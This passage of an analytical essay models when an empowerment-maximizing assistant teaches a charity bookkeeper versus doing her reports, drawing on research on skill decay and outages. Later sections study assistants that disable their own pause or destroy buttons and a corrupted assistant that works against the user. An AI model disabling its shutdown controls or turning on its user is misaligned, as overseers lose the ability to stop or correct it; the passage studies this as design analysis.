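For an assistant that expects to stay, this changes what to teach rather than whether to teach. A week of lessons on spreadsheet formulas gives the bookkeeper a backup skill that she may never use. A week on how to spot a wrong total, or on which figures the board will question, could improve every later report that the assistant builds for her. If the assistant might also leave, the two kinds of value add up. At γ = 0.9, a k of 0.1 bits is too small to justify a lesson by itself, but it lowers the break-even loss rate from 0.8% to about 0.4%.

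### Keeping the skill in practice

So far, we have assumed that she permanently keeps the ability to make her eight reports, even if she never makes one. Real skills need practice, which takes time the assistant could have spent building. Suppose that practice lowers her empowerment by 0.2 bits in every week that the assistant is present. This is a light practice schedule, since 0.2 bits is roughly the difference between getting sixteen reports in a week and getting fourteen.

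The cost recurs for as long as the assistant stays, so a third term enters:

Teaching − doing = −c + bγδ / [(1−γ)(1−γ(1−δ))] − 0.2 × γ(1−δ)/(1−γ(1−δ))

At γ = 0.9, the threshold rises from 0.8% to about 1.5%. If the assistant never leaves, the practice reduces empowerment by 1.8 bits in total, nearly as much as a second lesson would.

Upkeep weakens the case for teaching most when the assistant looks far ahead. At γ = 0.5, upkeep raises the threshold only from 50% to 52%, but at γ = 0.99 the threshold becomes about eleven times as high, going from 0.007% to 0.07%. This is because a patient assistant counts all the weeks she will spend practicing for an emergency that will probably never come. Teaching still needs only a small loss rate to win at that horizon, but it is no longer nearly certain to win.

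The amount of practice needed may depend on how reliable the AI is. In Singh and colleagues' model, a worker practices partly by taking over when the AI fails, so a more reliable AI reduces both her need for the skill and her chances to use it. With the learning and forgetting rates from one of their examples, a worker whose AI fails 45% of the time must be involved in 57% of the workflow to keep her skill steady. By the same formula, she must be involved in 86% of it if the AI fails 10% of the time, and 98% if it fails 1% of the time. Caosun and Aral make an equally pessimistic assumption, that an analyst who uses AI for half of her time ends up with half of her potential skill. If either paper is close to right, 0.2 bits is far too low.

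Both rules describe skills that fade when an AI does the work. A skill she uses while working with the AI, such as checking its totals, needs no separate practice. In the formula, upkeep and the joint benefit k apply to the same weeks with opposite signs, so only their difference affects the result.

### Giving extra weight to the worst weeks

The plain sum treats a drop from 4 bits to 2 as being as bad as a drop from 2 to 0. Heitzig and Potham prefer a sum in which the second drop is worse. Their formula has three settings, which control how heavily it penalizes inequality between people, unevenness over time and uncertainty. With one person and all three set to 1, the assistant minimizes the expected discounted sum of 2^(−I), where I is her power in each week. They chose this curve with comparisons between people in mind, because it ensures that no gain to someone who already has at least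 1 bit can make up for taking another person from 1 bit to 0.

The scores are now 1/16 when the assistant builds for her, 1/4 during the lesson, 1/8 when she is alone with the skill and 1 when she is alone without it, with lower scores being better. The loss from the lesson becomes 1/4 − 1/16 = 3/16, and the reserve value becomes 1 − 1/8 = 7/8. The rest of the derivation is unchanged, so putting these values into the formula for δ* lowers the threshold at γ = 0.9 from 0.8% to about 0.24%. The threshold falls because this scale treats a week with four reports instead of sixteen as a small loss, but a week with one instead of eight as close to the worst possible outcome.

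Stronger aversion to uncertainty also favors teaching. Raising that setting from 1 to 2 lowers the threshold to about 0.06%, because it gives more weight to histories in which the assistant disappears early, which is when a lesson helps most.

An assistant with this objective avoids the point where her power is lowest, so it does not always favor teaching more. Suppose the lesson takes up the whole week and leaves her with a single report, and she could make four by herself even without the lesson. The lesson is then her worst week. At γ = 0.9, an assistant that maximizes the plain sum would teach once the loss rate reaches 7.4%, but one that is averse to low power would wait until it reaches 33%. The second assistant has reason to spread a lesson over several weeks rather than give it all at once.

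An assistant that never leaves has no reason to teach in either version. Heitzig and Potham's assistant would still sometimes teach, because it chooses actions at random, with better odds for higher scores, as a precaution against errors in its own measure. With the setting from their 2025 experiment and δ = 0, it would teach 21% of the time at γ = 0.9 and 46% of the time at γ = 0.99. The rate rises because the two scores are nearly equal when the assistant looks far enough ahead. An observer who saw a far-sighted assistant teaching about half of its users could easily mistake this for a preference for teaching.

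### Reports that can wait

She loses the full 2 bits during the lesson only if a report she can't have this week is one she never gets. Heitzig and Potham's own measure gives a smaller loss because it counts the chance that she *ever* reaches a goal, reduced somewhat for the delay. The help she expects after the lesson therefore already counts during it.

Suppose that a week's delay reduces a goal's value to 0.9, and that the twelve reports missing from the lesson week all arrive one week later. Her power during the lesson is then log₂(4 + 12 × 0.9²) = 3.78 bits instead of 2. The loss from the lesson falls to 0.22 bits, and the threshold at γ = 0.9 falls to about 0.08%, a tenth of what it was. It is therefore better to teach when nothing is due, since a lesson that could be worthwhile in a quiet August could be a mistake in the week before the annual accounts. If the assistant never leaves,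 though, teaching is still 0.22 bits worse than doing the task.

### Which way each assumption pushes

Each row of the table below changes one thing in the basic model. The thresholds are for γ = 0.9 unless the table gives another value.

| Assumption | Favors | Break-even loss rate per week |
|---|---|---|
| Basic model | – | 0.8% |
| Shorter horizon (γ = 0.5) | Doing | 50% |
| Longer horizon (γ = 0.99) | Teaching, if the assistant might leave | 0.007% |
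| Assistant certain to stay (δ = 0) | Doing, at every horizon | – |
| Skill adds more than 0.22 bits a week to joint work | Teaching | None needed |
| Skill needs 0.2 bits of practice a week | Doing | 1.5% |
| Extra weight on weeks of low power | Teaching, unless the lesson is the low point | 0.24% |
| She can already make eight reports and learns seven more | Doing | 3.1% |
| Assistant can build 32 kinds of report | Doing | 1.2% |
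| Reports can wait a week | Teaching | 0.08% |

In the model, b is known, but b describes how she would manage alone, and an assistant that is always there never sees that. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues suggest using logs of how often people achieve their goals to estimate how much power they retain. Logs of a person working with an AI would show the 4 bits, but they would give little evidence of whether she has 3 bits or none without it, unless somebody arranged for her to work alone from time to time.

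It also counts all sixteen reports equally, which the standard in *Who's in Charge?* would not do. That standard covers skills a person needs to see the world accurately. Telling whether the charity is running out of money might be one of them, but few other spreadsheet skills would be. A measure built on that standard would give the two kinds of skill very different reserve values.

In the model, the bookkeeper can use the skill only in the same job, after the assistant has gone. When Singh and colleagues let workers move between employers, skill gains a second use, because people choose jobs that build it. A firm may then invest most in its more skilled workers, the reverse of the earlier result. The bookkeeper might likewise take her formulas to a job without an assistant, which a list of goals covering only this charity's reports would miss.

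The loss rate is fixed here, but an assistant may be able to influence it. Heitzig and Potham find that their assistant would usually disable a button that destroys it, to avoid leaving the person permanently with less power. An assistant could therefore protect her from that loss either by staying in service or by teaching her, and the objective has no built-in preference for teaching, which leaves her independent.

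Finally, the model assumes a single lesson that takes a week, after which the person either keeps the skill for good or maintains it with constant effort. In practice, people learn and forget gradually, and how much they rely on an AI changes as they do. *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation* (2026) describes a feedback loop in which good results from the AI lead a person to delegate more, so they practice less and delegating looks even better. In that paper's model, a boundary separates starting points that lead to lasting learning from those that lead to lasting skill loss, and a more capable AI makes more starting points lead to skill loss. Two people with slightly different skills could therefore receive the same help, and one could keep learning while the other loses skill.

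## How does the horizon matter when people learn and forget gradually?

A lesson that takes exactly one week is a simplification. The bookkeeper would more likely learn formulas by using them, make mistakes, and forget some formulas in months when the assistant builds everything. Researchers have modeled this slower learning, but none of their models maximizes empowerment. They evaluate outcomes by prediction errors, output or a worker's welfare, so their results carry over only where those measures track power.

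### A doctor who learns by using the tests

*AI-Assisted Decision Making with Human Learning* (Noti, Donahue and colleagues, 2025) studies an algorithm that chooses which information a person sees. In the paper's example, a doctor estimates a patient's risk of infection from the results of tests that the algorithm picks. Each test has a true weight, which is how much its result should move the estimate, and the doctor has her own belief about that weight. Each time she uses a test, her belief moves closer to the truth. The algorithm picks tests to minimize the discounted sum of her squared errors.

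If the doctor skips a test, her expected squared error grows by the square of its true weight, because she misses what the test would have told her. If she uses it, the error grows by the square of the gap between the true weight and her own:

| Test | True weight | Doctor's weight | Error if she skips it | Error if she uses it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.09 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.04 | 0 |
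| 3 | 0.1 | 0.15 | 0.01 | 0.0025 |

Test 1 carries the most information, but the doctor overrates it so badly that seeing it makes her estimate worse. For a single patient, it is best to show her tests 2 and 3, which gives a total error of 0.0925. Showing her all three gives 0.2525, worse than the 0.14 she would get with no tests.

Now suppose she learns a test's true weight after using it once. If the algorithm teaches her by showing all three tests, her error is 0.2525 with the first patient and 0 with everyone after that. If it shows her only tests 2 and 3, her error is 0.0925 with the first patient and 0.09 with every later one, because she never learns test 1's weight. When every patient counts equally, teaching gives a higher total error after two patients (0.2525 against 0.1825) but a lower one after three (0.2525 against 0.2725). With a discount factor of γ, teaching adds 0.16 to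 the error in the first round and removes 0.09 in every later round. The discounted sum of those later reductions is 0.09 × γ/(1−γ), so teaching is better if γ is above 0.64.

Slower learning requires more patience. If each use of test 1 corrects half of her remaining misjudgment, γ has to exceed 0.70, and if each use corrects a tenth, 0.90.

Noti and colleagues prove that both patterns hold in general. As γ rises, the algorithm picks more informative sets of tests, and above some value of γ it picks the most informative set allowed, however badly the person misreads it at first. At any given γ, a faster learner gets a set at least as informative as a slower learner's. They also prove that the algorithm never needs to change its selection over time. It has no reason to start with the familiar tests and add the hard one later, because every round in the model is alike and a test worth learning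 later is worth learning now. The bookkeeper's workload varies from week to week, so a lesson in a quiet August suited her better than one just before the annual accounts.

The algorithm needs an estimate of what the person believes and how fast she learns. Errors in these estimates do limited harm, since a small error changes which test the algorithm selects only when two tests are about equally valuable.

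### Why patience always leads to teaching in this model

A patient enough algorithm always teaches the doctor, whereas an assistant that was certain to stay never taught the bookkeeper, however far ahead it looked. The cases differ because the doctor always makes the final estimate, so the algorithm can't do the task itself. Noti and colleagues assume this because law and ethics often require a human to answer for the decision. If the algorithm could make the estimate itself from all three tests, its error would be 0 from the first patient on, and teaching the doctor would not reduce it.

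The theorem on patience is therefore evidence about skills that improve joint work, where teaching brings a return in every period. For the bookkeeper, it applies to tasks she can't hand over, such as answering the board's questions in person, but not to building spreadsheets.

Noti and colleagues also point out that γ can stand for the chance that the collaboration continues for another round. The algorithm then has less reason to teach when the collaboration will probably end soon. For the bookkeeper, a higher chance of losing the assistant favored teaching, because the bookkeeper goes on working and needs the skill. Noti and colleagues stop counting errors when the collaboration ends. A designer would therefore be wrong to set γ from how long customers usually keep their subscriptions, because the assistant would then teach least the people who are about to lose it.

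Nobody forgets anything in this model, so it has no bearing on whether an assistant should keep a person in practice.

### Skill that fades when the AI does the work

Huang and Vishnoi's *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation* adds forgetting and lets the person decide how much to delegate. She delegates more when the AI's recent results are better than her own, and nobody in the model maximizes anything over the long run.

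Let s be her skill, from 0 to 1, where 1 is the best possible performance. Let p be the share of tasks she delegates, and let a be the AI's skill, which is constant. The error on a task is (1−s)² if she does it and (1−a)² if the AI does. Skill and delegation then change as follows:

Change in s = s(1−s) × [ (1−p)(1−s) − D × p × s ]

Change in p = κ × p(1−p) × [ (1−s)² − (1−a)² ]

In the first equation, the tasks she does herself raise her skill, and they raise it faster when she has more left to learn. The tasks she delegates lower her skill, and they lower it faster when she has more to lose. D is the strength of this decay. In the second equation, she delegates more when her error is larger than the AI's and less when it is smaller, and κ is how quickly she adjusts. The factors s(1−s) and p(1−p) keep both numbers between 0 and 1.

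Suppose first that an employer's rule holds p constant. Her skill then settles where practice and decay balance:

s = (1−p) / (1−p + Dp)

With D = 2, a person who delegates half of her tasks ends up with a skill of one third, and a person who delegates a fifth of them ends up with two thirds. An expert and a beginner under the same rule end up equally skilled, and either can recover lost skill if the employer lowers p.

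When she adjusts p herself, the model has two stable outcomes. In one she has full skill and delegates nothing, and in the other she has no skill and delegates everything. Her starting point determines which one she reaches. For someone exactly as skilled as the AI, the tipping point is a delegated share of (1−a)/(1−a + Da). With D = 2, that is one third if the AI's skill is 0.5 and one ninth if it is 0.8.

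For example, suppose a person with a skill of 0.5 delegates a fifth of her tasks. If the AI's skill is also 0.5, she is below the tipping point of one third, so she gradually delegates less and ends up with full skill. If the AI's skill is 0.8, the tipping point is one ninth for someone as skilled as the AI and no higher for her, so she is above it and ends up with no skill. Huang and Vishnoi prove that a more capable AI never raises the tipping point, whatever the person's skill.

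The extreme outcomes of 0 and 1 come from simplifications. In one variant, the person also learns by studying what the AI produces. If that learning has strength L, the low outcome rises from 0 to La/(L + D), which is 0.27 for L = 1, D = 2 and a = 0.8. Huang and Vishnoi still found two outcomes in this variant, as they did with several skills at once and with people who misjudge how good the AI is. *Skill erosion, individual memory and the reversibility of AI adoption* (2026) models whole populations, in which the skill of people who do not use AI partly determines whether everyone ends up using it.

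### What a short horizon misses

An assistant with a short horizon fulfills each request as it comes. This gives the person better immediate results as long as the AI is more skilled than she is. Huang and Vishnoi prove that a person who starts out less skilled than the AI does better at first by delegating, but eventually gets worse results than if she had never had the AI. This shortfall shrinks to nothing if she ends up fully skilled anyway, but it is permanent if she ends up with no skill.

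The losses from relying on the AI begin no later than when the person would have overtaken it by practicing alone. By the model's equations, a person with a skill of 0.4 would need 0.74 units of time to overtake an AI with a skill of 0.5, but 5.1 units to overtake one with a skill of 0.8. So the loss can stay hidden for much longer when the AI is better.

The equations also give the horizon beyond which practice reduces total error. Suppose one person starts at a skill of 0.4 and does every task alone, while another delegates every task to an AI. If all errors count equally, the person working alone has the lower total error after 1.6 units of time when the AI's skill is 0.5, and after about 22 units when it is 0.8. With the stronger AI, practice adds more error early on and can save less later, because the person's error starts 0.32 above the AI's and can end at most 0.04 below it.

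With a perfect AI, no horizon is long enough for practicing alone to beat delegating. The model assumes that anyone who practices alone will eventually overtake any less-than-perfect AI, which limits how widely the theorem applies. This assumption is plausible for a student with a mediocre tutor program, but in tasks where AI outperforms the best humans, people who delegate never fall behind people who don't, as long as the AI is available. The only reasons to keep the skill are then that the AI might be unavailable or that the skill adds something to joint work.

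The tipping point rises with skill, so a little delegation can cause a beginner to lose skill, while a practiced person can delegate more without that risk. It is therefore safer for an assistant to teach first and take over tasks later than to do the reverse. An assistant could also make delegation less tempting, for example by adding a small delay. In the model, a penalty of 0.21 per delegated task makes an AI with a skill of 0.8 only as tempting as one with a skill of 0.5, which is enough to return the person in the earlier example to full skill.

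An assistant can end up with a short horizon even if nobody chose a low γ. *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* (2026) notes that users' immediate preferences often favor help that saves effort and may reveal little about whether that help strengthens or weakens their abilities. There is some sign of the same delay outside the models. *Metacognitive Scaffolds Create Productive Friction for AI-Assisted Knowledge Work* (2026) cites a high-stakes workplace where early gains hid a decline in experts' judgment that was noticed only later. The randomized trials in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) found that people did worse on their own after AI help.

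### When more help lowers output

So far the AI's skill has been constant while a person chose how much to use it. Aouad and colleagues study how improving the AI affects long-run output. In their model, each user chooses her effort to maximize her immediate output minus a penalty for effort. She therefore works until she reaches a certain level. The AI's help counts toward that level, so she makes less effort when the help is better. Her skill rises with effort and decays at a constant rate.

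An example with invented numbers shows how output can fall. Suppose skilled people contribute 1 unit through their skill and unskilled people contribute 0. Effort and help from AI add to this, and everyone aims for a total of 2. Output equals the total up to 2, and each unit beyond that adds half a unit. Unskilled people become skilled at a rate of 0.1 plus their effort, and skilled people lose their skill at a rate of 1.

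| AI help | Effort of an unskilled person | Share of people who are skilled | Average output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 52% | 2.00 |
| 1.6 | 0.4 | 33% | 2.10 |
| 2 | 0 | 9% | 2.05 |
| 3 | 0 | 9% | 2.55 |

At first, better help raises average output because skilled people produce more with it. As help improves from 1.6 to 2, output falls because unskilled people make so little effort that few of them become skilled. Beyond 2, nobody makes any effort, so better help can't reduce effort further, and output rises again.

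The fall in this example is small, but Aouad and colleagues prove that it can be arbitrarily large. It occurs when skill decays fast enough and better help slows the growth of skill by a larger percentage than it widens the output gap between neighboring skill levels. If skill hardly decays, nearly everyone reaches the top level eventually. Aouad and colleagues therefore expect the problem with newly learned, advanced skills, such as using an unfamiliar programming library, and not with foundational ones. They report that the result also holds for users who look ahead.

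In this model, better help never lowers output among people of the same skill level. Average output falls only because fewer people are skilled. An assistant would never detect the problem if it judged its help by comparing equally skilled people, or if its designers held people's behavior constant during training.

Aouad and colleagues describe a second way output can fall, even when people lose no skill. If the AI sometimes fails and people must choose their effort before they know whether it will, an AI that is more capable but no more reliable can lead them to make too little effort for the times when it fails.

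### Far-sighted people who still lose skill

A decision-maker who looks ahead can still let a person's skill decline. Caosun and Aral model a decision-maker who sets how much a worker uses AI over time and weighs immediate output against skill loss. They find cases, which they call *steady-state loss*, where adopting the AI is rational even though the worker ends up less productive than before.

For example, suppose an AI adds 2 units of output in each of the first ten weeks, but the worker's skill then has faded enough to leave output permanently 1 unit below its original level. At γ = 0.9, the gains are worth 13.0 units and the losses 3.5, so a decision-maker who foresees both still adopts the AI. Adoption is a net loss only when γ exceeds 0.96.

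The *augmentation trap* is a worse case, in which AI leaves the worker with lower lifetime welfare than she would have had without it. According to the summary of this result in *The Capability Transfer* (2026), a worker can fall into the trap if whoever sets her AI use looks less far ahead than she does, or if the firm ignores what the skill is worth to her personally. In the example, a manager with γ = 0.9 adopts the AI, but for a worker with γ = 0.99, the same gains are worth 19 units and the losses 90.

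An empowerment-maximizing assistant is in the manager's position, because its designers choose its γ and the person bears the result. If its horizon is shorter than hers, it can put her in the trap while maximizing its own score. The same can happen if its list of goals leaves out uses she has for the skill elsewhere, such as in a better job. *The Capability Transfer* points out that AI raises short-run productivity whether or not its adoption does harm later, so output figures would not reveal the mistake in time.

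### How fast do skills fade?

The models give directions, but an assistant that has to choose between teaching and doing also needs to know how quickly the person will forget. Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, fitted forgetting rates to evidence from four fields:

| Skill | Evidence | Fitted rate of loss |
|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | Exam scores 17% lower than a control group's after four sessions with GPT-4 | 4.7% per session |
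| Finding growths during colonoscopy | Detection rate down 21% after 12 weeks with AI | 2% per week |
| Finding one's way | Correlation of −0.68 between GPS use and spatial memory over three years | 1% per month |
| Flying an airliner | 38% of pilots failed basic awareness tasks | 0.2% per month |

These rates are weak evidence. Each was calculated by fitting a smooth decline to a single point in time. Losing 2% a week for 12 weeks leaves about 79% of a skill, which matches the colonoscopy result, but a sharp drop in the first two weeks followed by no further loss would match it too. Park and colleagues acknowledge that such a fit has zero degrees of freedom. They also converted the correlation for GPS users into a decline of 30%, and the pilots' failure rate into a decline of 38% over an assumed twenty years of autopilot use. The mathematics result compares two groups of students, so one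 group may have learned less rather than forgotten anything.

The rates are also measured in different time units. Park and colleagues describe them as spanning a factor of about 25, but this compares a rate per session with a rate per month. When both are converted to weekly rates, the colonoscopy rate is more than 40 times the pilots' rate.

They also fitted their model to two decades of international mathematics scores from 15 countries. The fit was close, but they used internet adoption as a proxy for delegation, and students don't necessarily delegate more of their mathematics in countries where more people go online. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) observes that surveys taken at one moment link heavier AI use to weaker critical thinking without establishing that anyone's skill declined.

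A better method, proposed by Huang and Vishnoi, is to give people randomly chosen tasks without AI at regular intervals and estimate skill decay from the whole series. The tasks have to be random because people choose which work to keep for themselves. So far, Huang and Vishnoi have demonstrated the calculation only on invented data.

The uncertainty about these rates matters most to a far-sighted assistant. Suppose the bookkeeper keeps a fraction f of her lesson's reserve value for each week that the assistant works for her, and stops forgetting once she is alone. For small loss rates, the break-even rate from the one-lesson model then becomes approximately

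δ* ≈ (c/b) × (1−γ)(1−fγ)/γ

If she forgets 2% a week, the threshold at γ = 0.99 rises from 0.007% to 0.02%, and at 10% a week it rises to 0.07%. At γ = 0.9, the same rates raise it from 0.8% to only 0.9% and 1.5%. Forgetting also makes lengthening the horizon matter less. Doubling a long horizon cuts the threshold to about a quarter if she never forgets, but only halves it if she does forget and the horizon is much longer than the skill lasts.

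## What should the assistant assume about its own future availability?

In the one-lesson model, the choice between teaching and doing depends heavily on how long the assistant expects to be available. Its designers could let it estimate this from experience or set the number by hand. To counter dependence, Heitzig and Potham propose setting it by hand to a pessimistic value.

### An assistant that expects to break down

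Heitzig and Potham's assistant plans with a world model that predicts what will follow from each action. The designer wraps this model in a second layer that adds a chance δ, at every step, that the assistant becomes defunct and does nothing. The bookkeeper then has to manage alone in some of the predicted futures, so the lesson gains value.

They suggest a rate above 1−γ, without deriving it. In the one-lesson model, if the loss of the assistant is permanent and δ equals 1−γ, the assistant expects to be absent for a share 1/(1+γ) of the discounted future after the first week, which is always more than half. At γ = 0.9 the rate is 10% a week, about twelve times the break-even rate. Providing the lesson means giving up 2 bits, but an assistant with this assumption would give up as much as 14 bits, or 149 at γ = 0.99. Following the suggestion would probably produce an assistant that teaches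 far too much.

The proposal covers an assistant that becomes "temporarily or permanently" defunct, and the two cases give very different results. In the paper's appendix the failed assistant does nothing, but in the conclusion it acts at random, which would be worse for a person who kept relying on it. Heitzig and Potham made the same proposal in 2025 but did not test it in their locked-door experiment and have not tested it since.

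### Outages that end

Suppose that in each later week the assistant is unavailable with chance u, whatever happened the week before. The expected discounted number of weeks without it is then uγ/(1−γ), so

Teaching − doing = −c + b × uγ/(1−γ)

Teaching gives the person more power if u exceeds c(1−γ)/(γb). For c = 2 and b = 3, the table lists this threshold, the threshold for a permanent loss, and the threshold for a case in between, where the assistant returns after four weeks on average.

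| Discount factor per week | Permanent loss | Outages of four weeks on average | Separate one-week outages |
|---|---|---|---|
| γ = 0.5 | 50% | 63% | 67% |
| γ = 0.9 | 0.8% | 2.6% | 7.4% |
| γ = 0.99 | 0.007% | 0.17% | 0.7% |

The gap widens with the horizon because a permanent loss affects every remaining week, while an outage affects only one. If designers applied the 1−γ rule to one-week outages, the assistant would expect only about one discounted week without its help. At γ = 0.9 it would still choose to teach, but only narrowly, because it would give up at most 2.7 bits for the lesson, compared with 14 for a permanent loss.

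Most recorded interruptions are much shorter than a week. *ChatGPT Issues* (2026), a notice on OpenAI's status page, reported degraded performance on November 5, 2026. IsAIDownNow's *ChatGPT problems on 25 November 2026* (2026) lists 4 hours and 24 minutes of raised error rates. Schenck's *OpenAI confirms ChatGPT service disruption. Here's what's happening* (2026) reported that the company was investigating another limited disruption on December 1.

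If the bookkeeper lost the assistant completely for 4 hours and 24 minutes of working time each month, that would be about 2.8% of a 160-hour month. This is well below the threshold at γ = 0.9 but above the threshold at γ = 0.99, which is a little over an hour a month. This figure overstates the problem, because the disruptions were partial and a report due on Friday can usually wait until the afternoon. Short outages are mainly a reason to teach urgent tasks, such as paying staff on the last day of the month.

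A colleague with the same assistant may not be able to help, since one fault can affect many customers. *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (2025) classifies 156 serious incidents in systems that run language models as failures of infrastructure, model configuration, the software that runs the model, or operations. Engineers can repair all of these faults. But if the provider withdrew the model, raised its price beyond what the charity could pay, or lost the charity's permission to handle donor data, the bookkeeper might never get the assistant back. Such events belong in the permanent loss rate, where even a small chance matters, but a designer who estimated availability from outage logs alone would miss them.

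### An assistant that might turn against the person

Heitzig and Potham also suggest that the assistant should plan for the possibility of becoming corrupted. The designer adds a flag to the world model, with a small chance at each step that it switches on permanently. Once the flag is on, the person's power counts negatively in the assistant's score, so the assistant tries to reduce it. While the flag is off, the assistant still tries to make her powerful, but it plans for the possibility that a later version of itself may work against her.

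The possibility of corruption changes which skills are worth teaching. If the assistant stops, the bookkeeper notices at once and can make her eight reports by hand. A corrupted assistant might keep producing reports with wrong totals, and knowing how to build a spreadsheet would help her only if she noticed the errors. Knowing how to check totals against the bank statement would be more useful. If the assistant could also lock her out of the accounts, neither skill would help much. An assistant that plans for its own possible corruption therefore has reason to teach her, give her an offline copy of the accounts, and limit its own access.

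At the step where corruption occurs, the method reverses the sign of the long-term score, so that the healthy assistant counts as a loss what the corrupted one counts as a gain. This works for a plain sum of bits, but not for the formula that Heitzig and Potham prefer. There the score is minus the logarithm of a discounted sum of penalties, and reversing its sign turns that sum into its reciprocal. If the person had the same power every week, corrupted futures would then carry only (1−γ)² as much weight as healthy ones, which is 1/100 at γ = 0.9 and 1/10,000 at γ = 0.99. An assistant that followed the instruction literally would almost ignore the danger. To avoid this, the designer could calculate the person's power in corrupted futures separately, using the ordinary formula.

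### A worker who has to take over

Singh and colleagues model a firm that keeps a worker as a fallback for when its AI fails. In their model, the AI's failures also affect how much the worker learns. The model distinguishes the AI's capability, a, which is the quality of its output when it works, from its reliability, 1−π, which is how often it works, where π is the chance of failure.

Suppose the worker's skill, s, is below the AI's capability, and the firm puts a share h of the work through her. Her skill in the next period is then

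Next skill = s + (a − s)(1−π) × [φπh − ε(1−h)]

Here φ is how fast a worker learns and ε is how fast her skill erodes. In one of the paper's examples, φ is 0.5, ε is 0.3, the AI's capability is 0.5 and it fails 45% of the time. If the worker's skill starts at 0.3, it rises to about 0.325 if she gets all the work and falls to 0.267 if she gets none.

The learning term contains π(1−π), which is largest when the AI fails half of the time. The model assumes this peak on the reasoning that people learn both from seeing good output and from having to manage without it. With φ = 0.5, a fully involved worker closes 12.5% of the gap between her skill and the AI's in each period if the AI fails half of the time, 4.5% if it fails one time in ten, and 0.5% if it fails one time in a hundred. Singh and colleagues tried other learning rules and found that the related peak in how much firms involve their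 workers weakens or disappears when people learn only from the AI's output or only from its failures. If the π(1−π) rule is roughly right, an assistant that is down for a few hours a month gives the bookkeeper almost no practice.

A single firm whose workers cannot leave picks one target skill level and involves each worker just enough to reach it. In the same example, where the AI's failure chance will fall to 35% in the next period, the target is 0.25. The firm involves workers with skill below about 0.22 in all of the work, those between 0.22 and 0.29 in part of it, and those above 0.29 in none. If the future failure chance is 30% instead, the target drops to 0.08 and the firm no longer involves any of the workers the model covers, so a modest gain in reliability can end practice altogether.

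Wages partly explain this. Fully involving the worker with a skill of 0.3 lowers output now by about 0.006 and raises expected output in the next period by about 0.020. The firm still chooses not to involve her fully because it would have to pay her more for the extra skill. An assistant that maximizes her empowerment pays no wages, so it should provide practice in some cases where the firm would not.

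### The ironies of automation

Singh and colleagues trace the underlying problem to *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), a paper about industrial plants where a computer runs the process and a human operator takes over when something goes wrong. The operator's skill fades because the computer does the work, yet taking over requires more skill than usual because the process is probably behaving abnormally. The most successful systems, which rarely need anyone to step in, may therefore need the greatest investment in operator training.

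Several of Bainbridge's observations suggest that the one-lesson model is too optimistic about what the bookkeeper can do alone. She argues that people retrieve knowledge efficiently only if they use it often, and that without practice they understand and remember little of what they learn in a classroom. They also need to know the current state of the work. Operators of manual plants came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. Likewise, a bookkeeper whose assistant stops in the middle of the annual accounts would first have to find out what it had already done, which could take up much of a four-hour outage.

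Bainbridge's warning about hidden faults applies to the corrupted assistant. Automatic control can compensate for a developing fault so well that nobody notices until it is beyond control, so she wants automatic systems to fail obviously. She also describes a limit to training, which is that a failure that gives no warning and has to be handled within seconds requires a reliable automatic response, however skilled people are.

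Her conclusion is compatible with the break-even formula, even though the formula gives a more reliable assistant less reason to teach. Bainbridge assumes that a person must be able to take over, and considers how much training this requires. The formula is for deciding whether that ability is worth the training. In a power plant it clearly is, because a failed takeover can be disastrous.

A score in bits can fail to reflect how serious a mistake during an outage would be. The bookkeeper's power ranges from 0 to 4 bits, so a lesson can never add more than 4 bits in a week. At γ = 0.9, a 2-bit lesson would be worth giving only if the chance of a one-week outage were at least 5.6%, however serious the consequences of a mistake. The score reflects a disaster only if the world model includes its lasting effects. For example, if a missed filing would close the charity, the model has to include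 her loss of power in all the following weeks as well.

### The pause button

People can also make an assistant unavailable on purpose. Heitzig and Potham analyze an assistant that can enable or disable its own pause button. Let d be the gap in bits between the person's power with the assistant and without it, and let p be the chance that she has it paused in any later period. Enabling the button gives her 1 bit more power, because she can now choose whether the assistant runs. It also reduces her power by d whenever she uses the button, an average loss of pγd. So the assistant leaves the button enabled roughly when

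pγd < 1

At γ = 0.99, p must be below about 0.10 for a gap of 10 bits and below about 0.5 for a gap of 2 bits. Heitzig and Potham found a limit of about one in eleven in a simulation where power was 100 bits with the assistant and 90 bits without it.

This condition matches a plain sum of bits. Their proof uses a milder penalty for low power than the objective they recommend elsewhere in the paper. With that objective and all of its settings at 1, the same comparison gives pγ(2^d − 1) < 1, which is much stricter when the gap is large:

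| What the bookkeeper can do alone | Gap d | Highest p, plain sum | Highest p, extra weight on low power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight reports | 1 bit | No limit | No limit |
| Four reports | 2 bits | 51% | 34% |
| Two reports | 3 bits | 34% | 14% |
| One report | 4 bits | 25% | 7% |

As the bookkeeper forgets how to make her reports, she moves down this table. A pause then takes more power away from her, so the assistant has more reason to prevent one. She would also find it harder to do without the assistant if she came to distrust it. An assistant that gives extra weight to low power favored teaching in the one-lesson model, but if she remains untaught, it disables the button sooner than an assistant without that weighting.

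Teaching her to make more reports alone moves her up the table and can change whether the assistant disables the pause button. Suppose she would pause the assistant in 30% of weeks. If she can make only one report alone, an assistant that maximizes the plain sum disables the button, which leaves her with 4 bits. If she can make eight, it enables the button, and she has about 4.7 bits on average. The lesson then adds 0.7 bits a week even if the assistant never breaks down, which at γ = 0.99 easily justifies a 2-bit lesson. An assistant whose model treats her skill as fixed would leave out this gain and disable the button.

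The extra bit comes from the list of goals, which includes having the assistant paused and having it running. If a designer left these off the list, enabling the button would add nothing, and the assistant would disable it whenever there was any chance of a pause. The analysis also treats pauses as random events with no benefit, but in practice someone might pause an assistant because it is doing damage. An assistant that planned for its own possible corruption would have a reason to value pauses, since a person is better off alone than with an assistant that works against her. A corrupted assistant would disable the button if it could, so the assistant would have to give up control of the button before becoming corrupted.

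A button that destroys the assistant has to meet a stricter condition. With γ = 0.99, a 10% chance of a pause and a gap of 4 bits, the assistant would add one only if the chance of her pressing it were below about 0.2% per week. Narrowing the gap to 1 bit raises this limit to about 0.5%. Teaching therefore makes the assistant only slightly more willing to be replaced.

### Would the assistant teach or protect itself?

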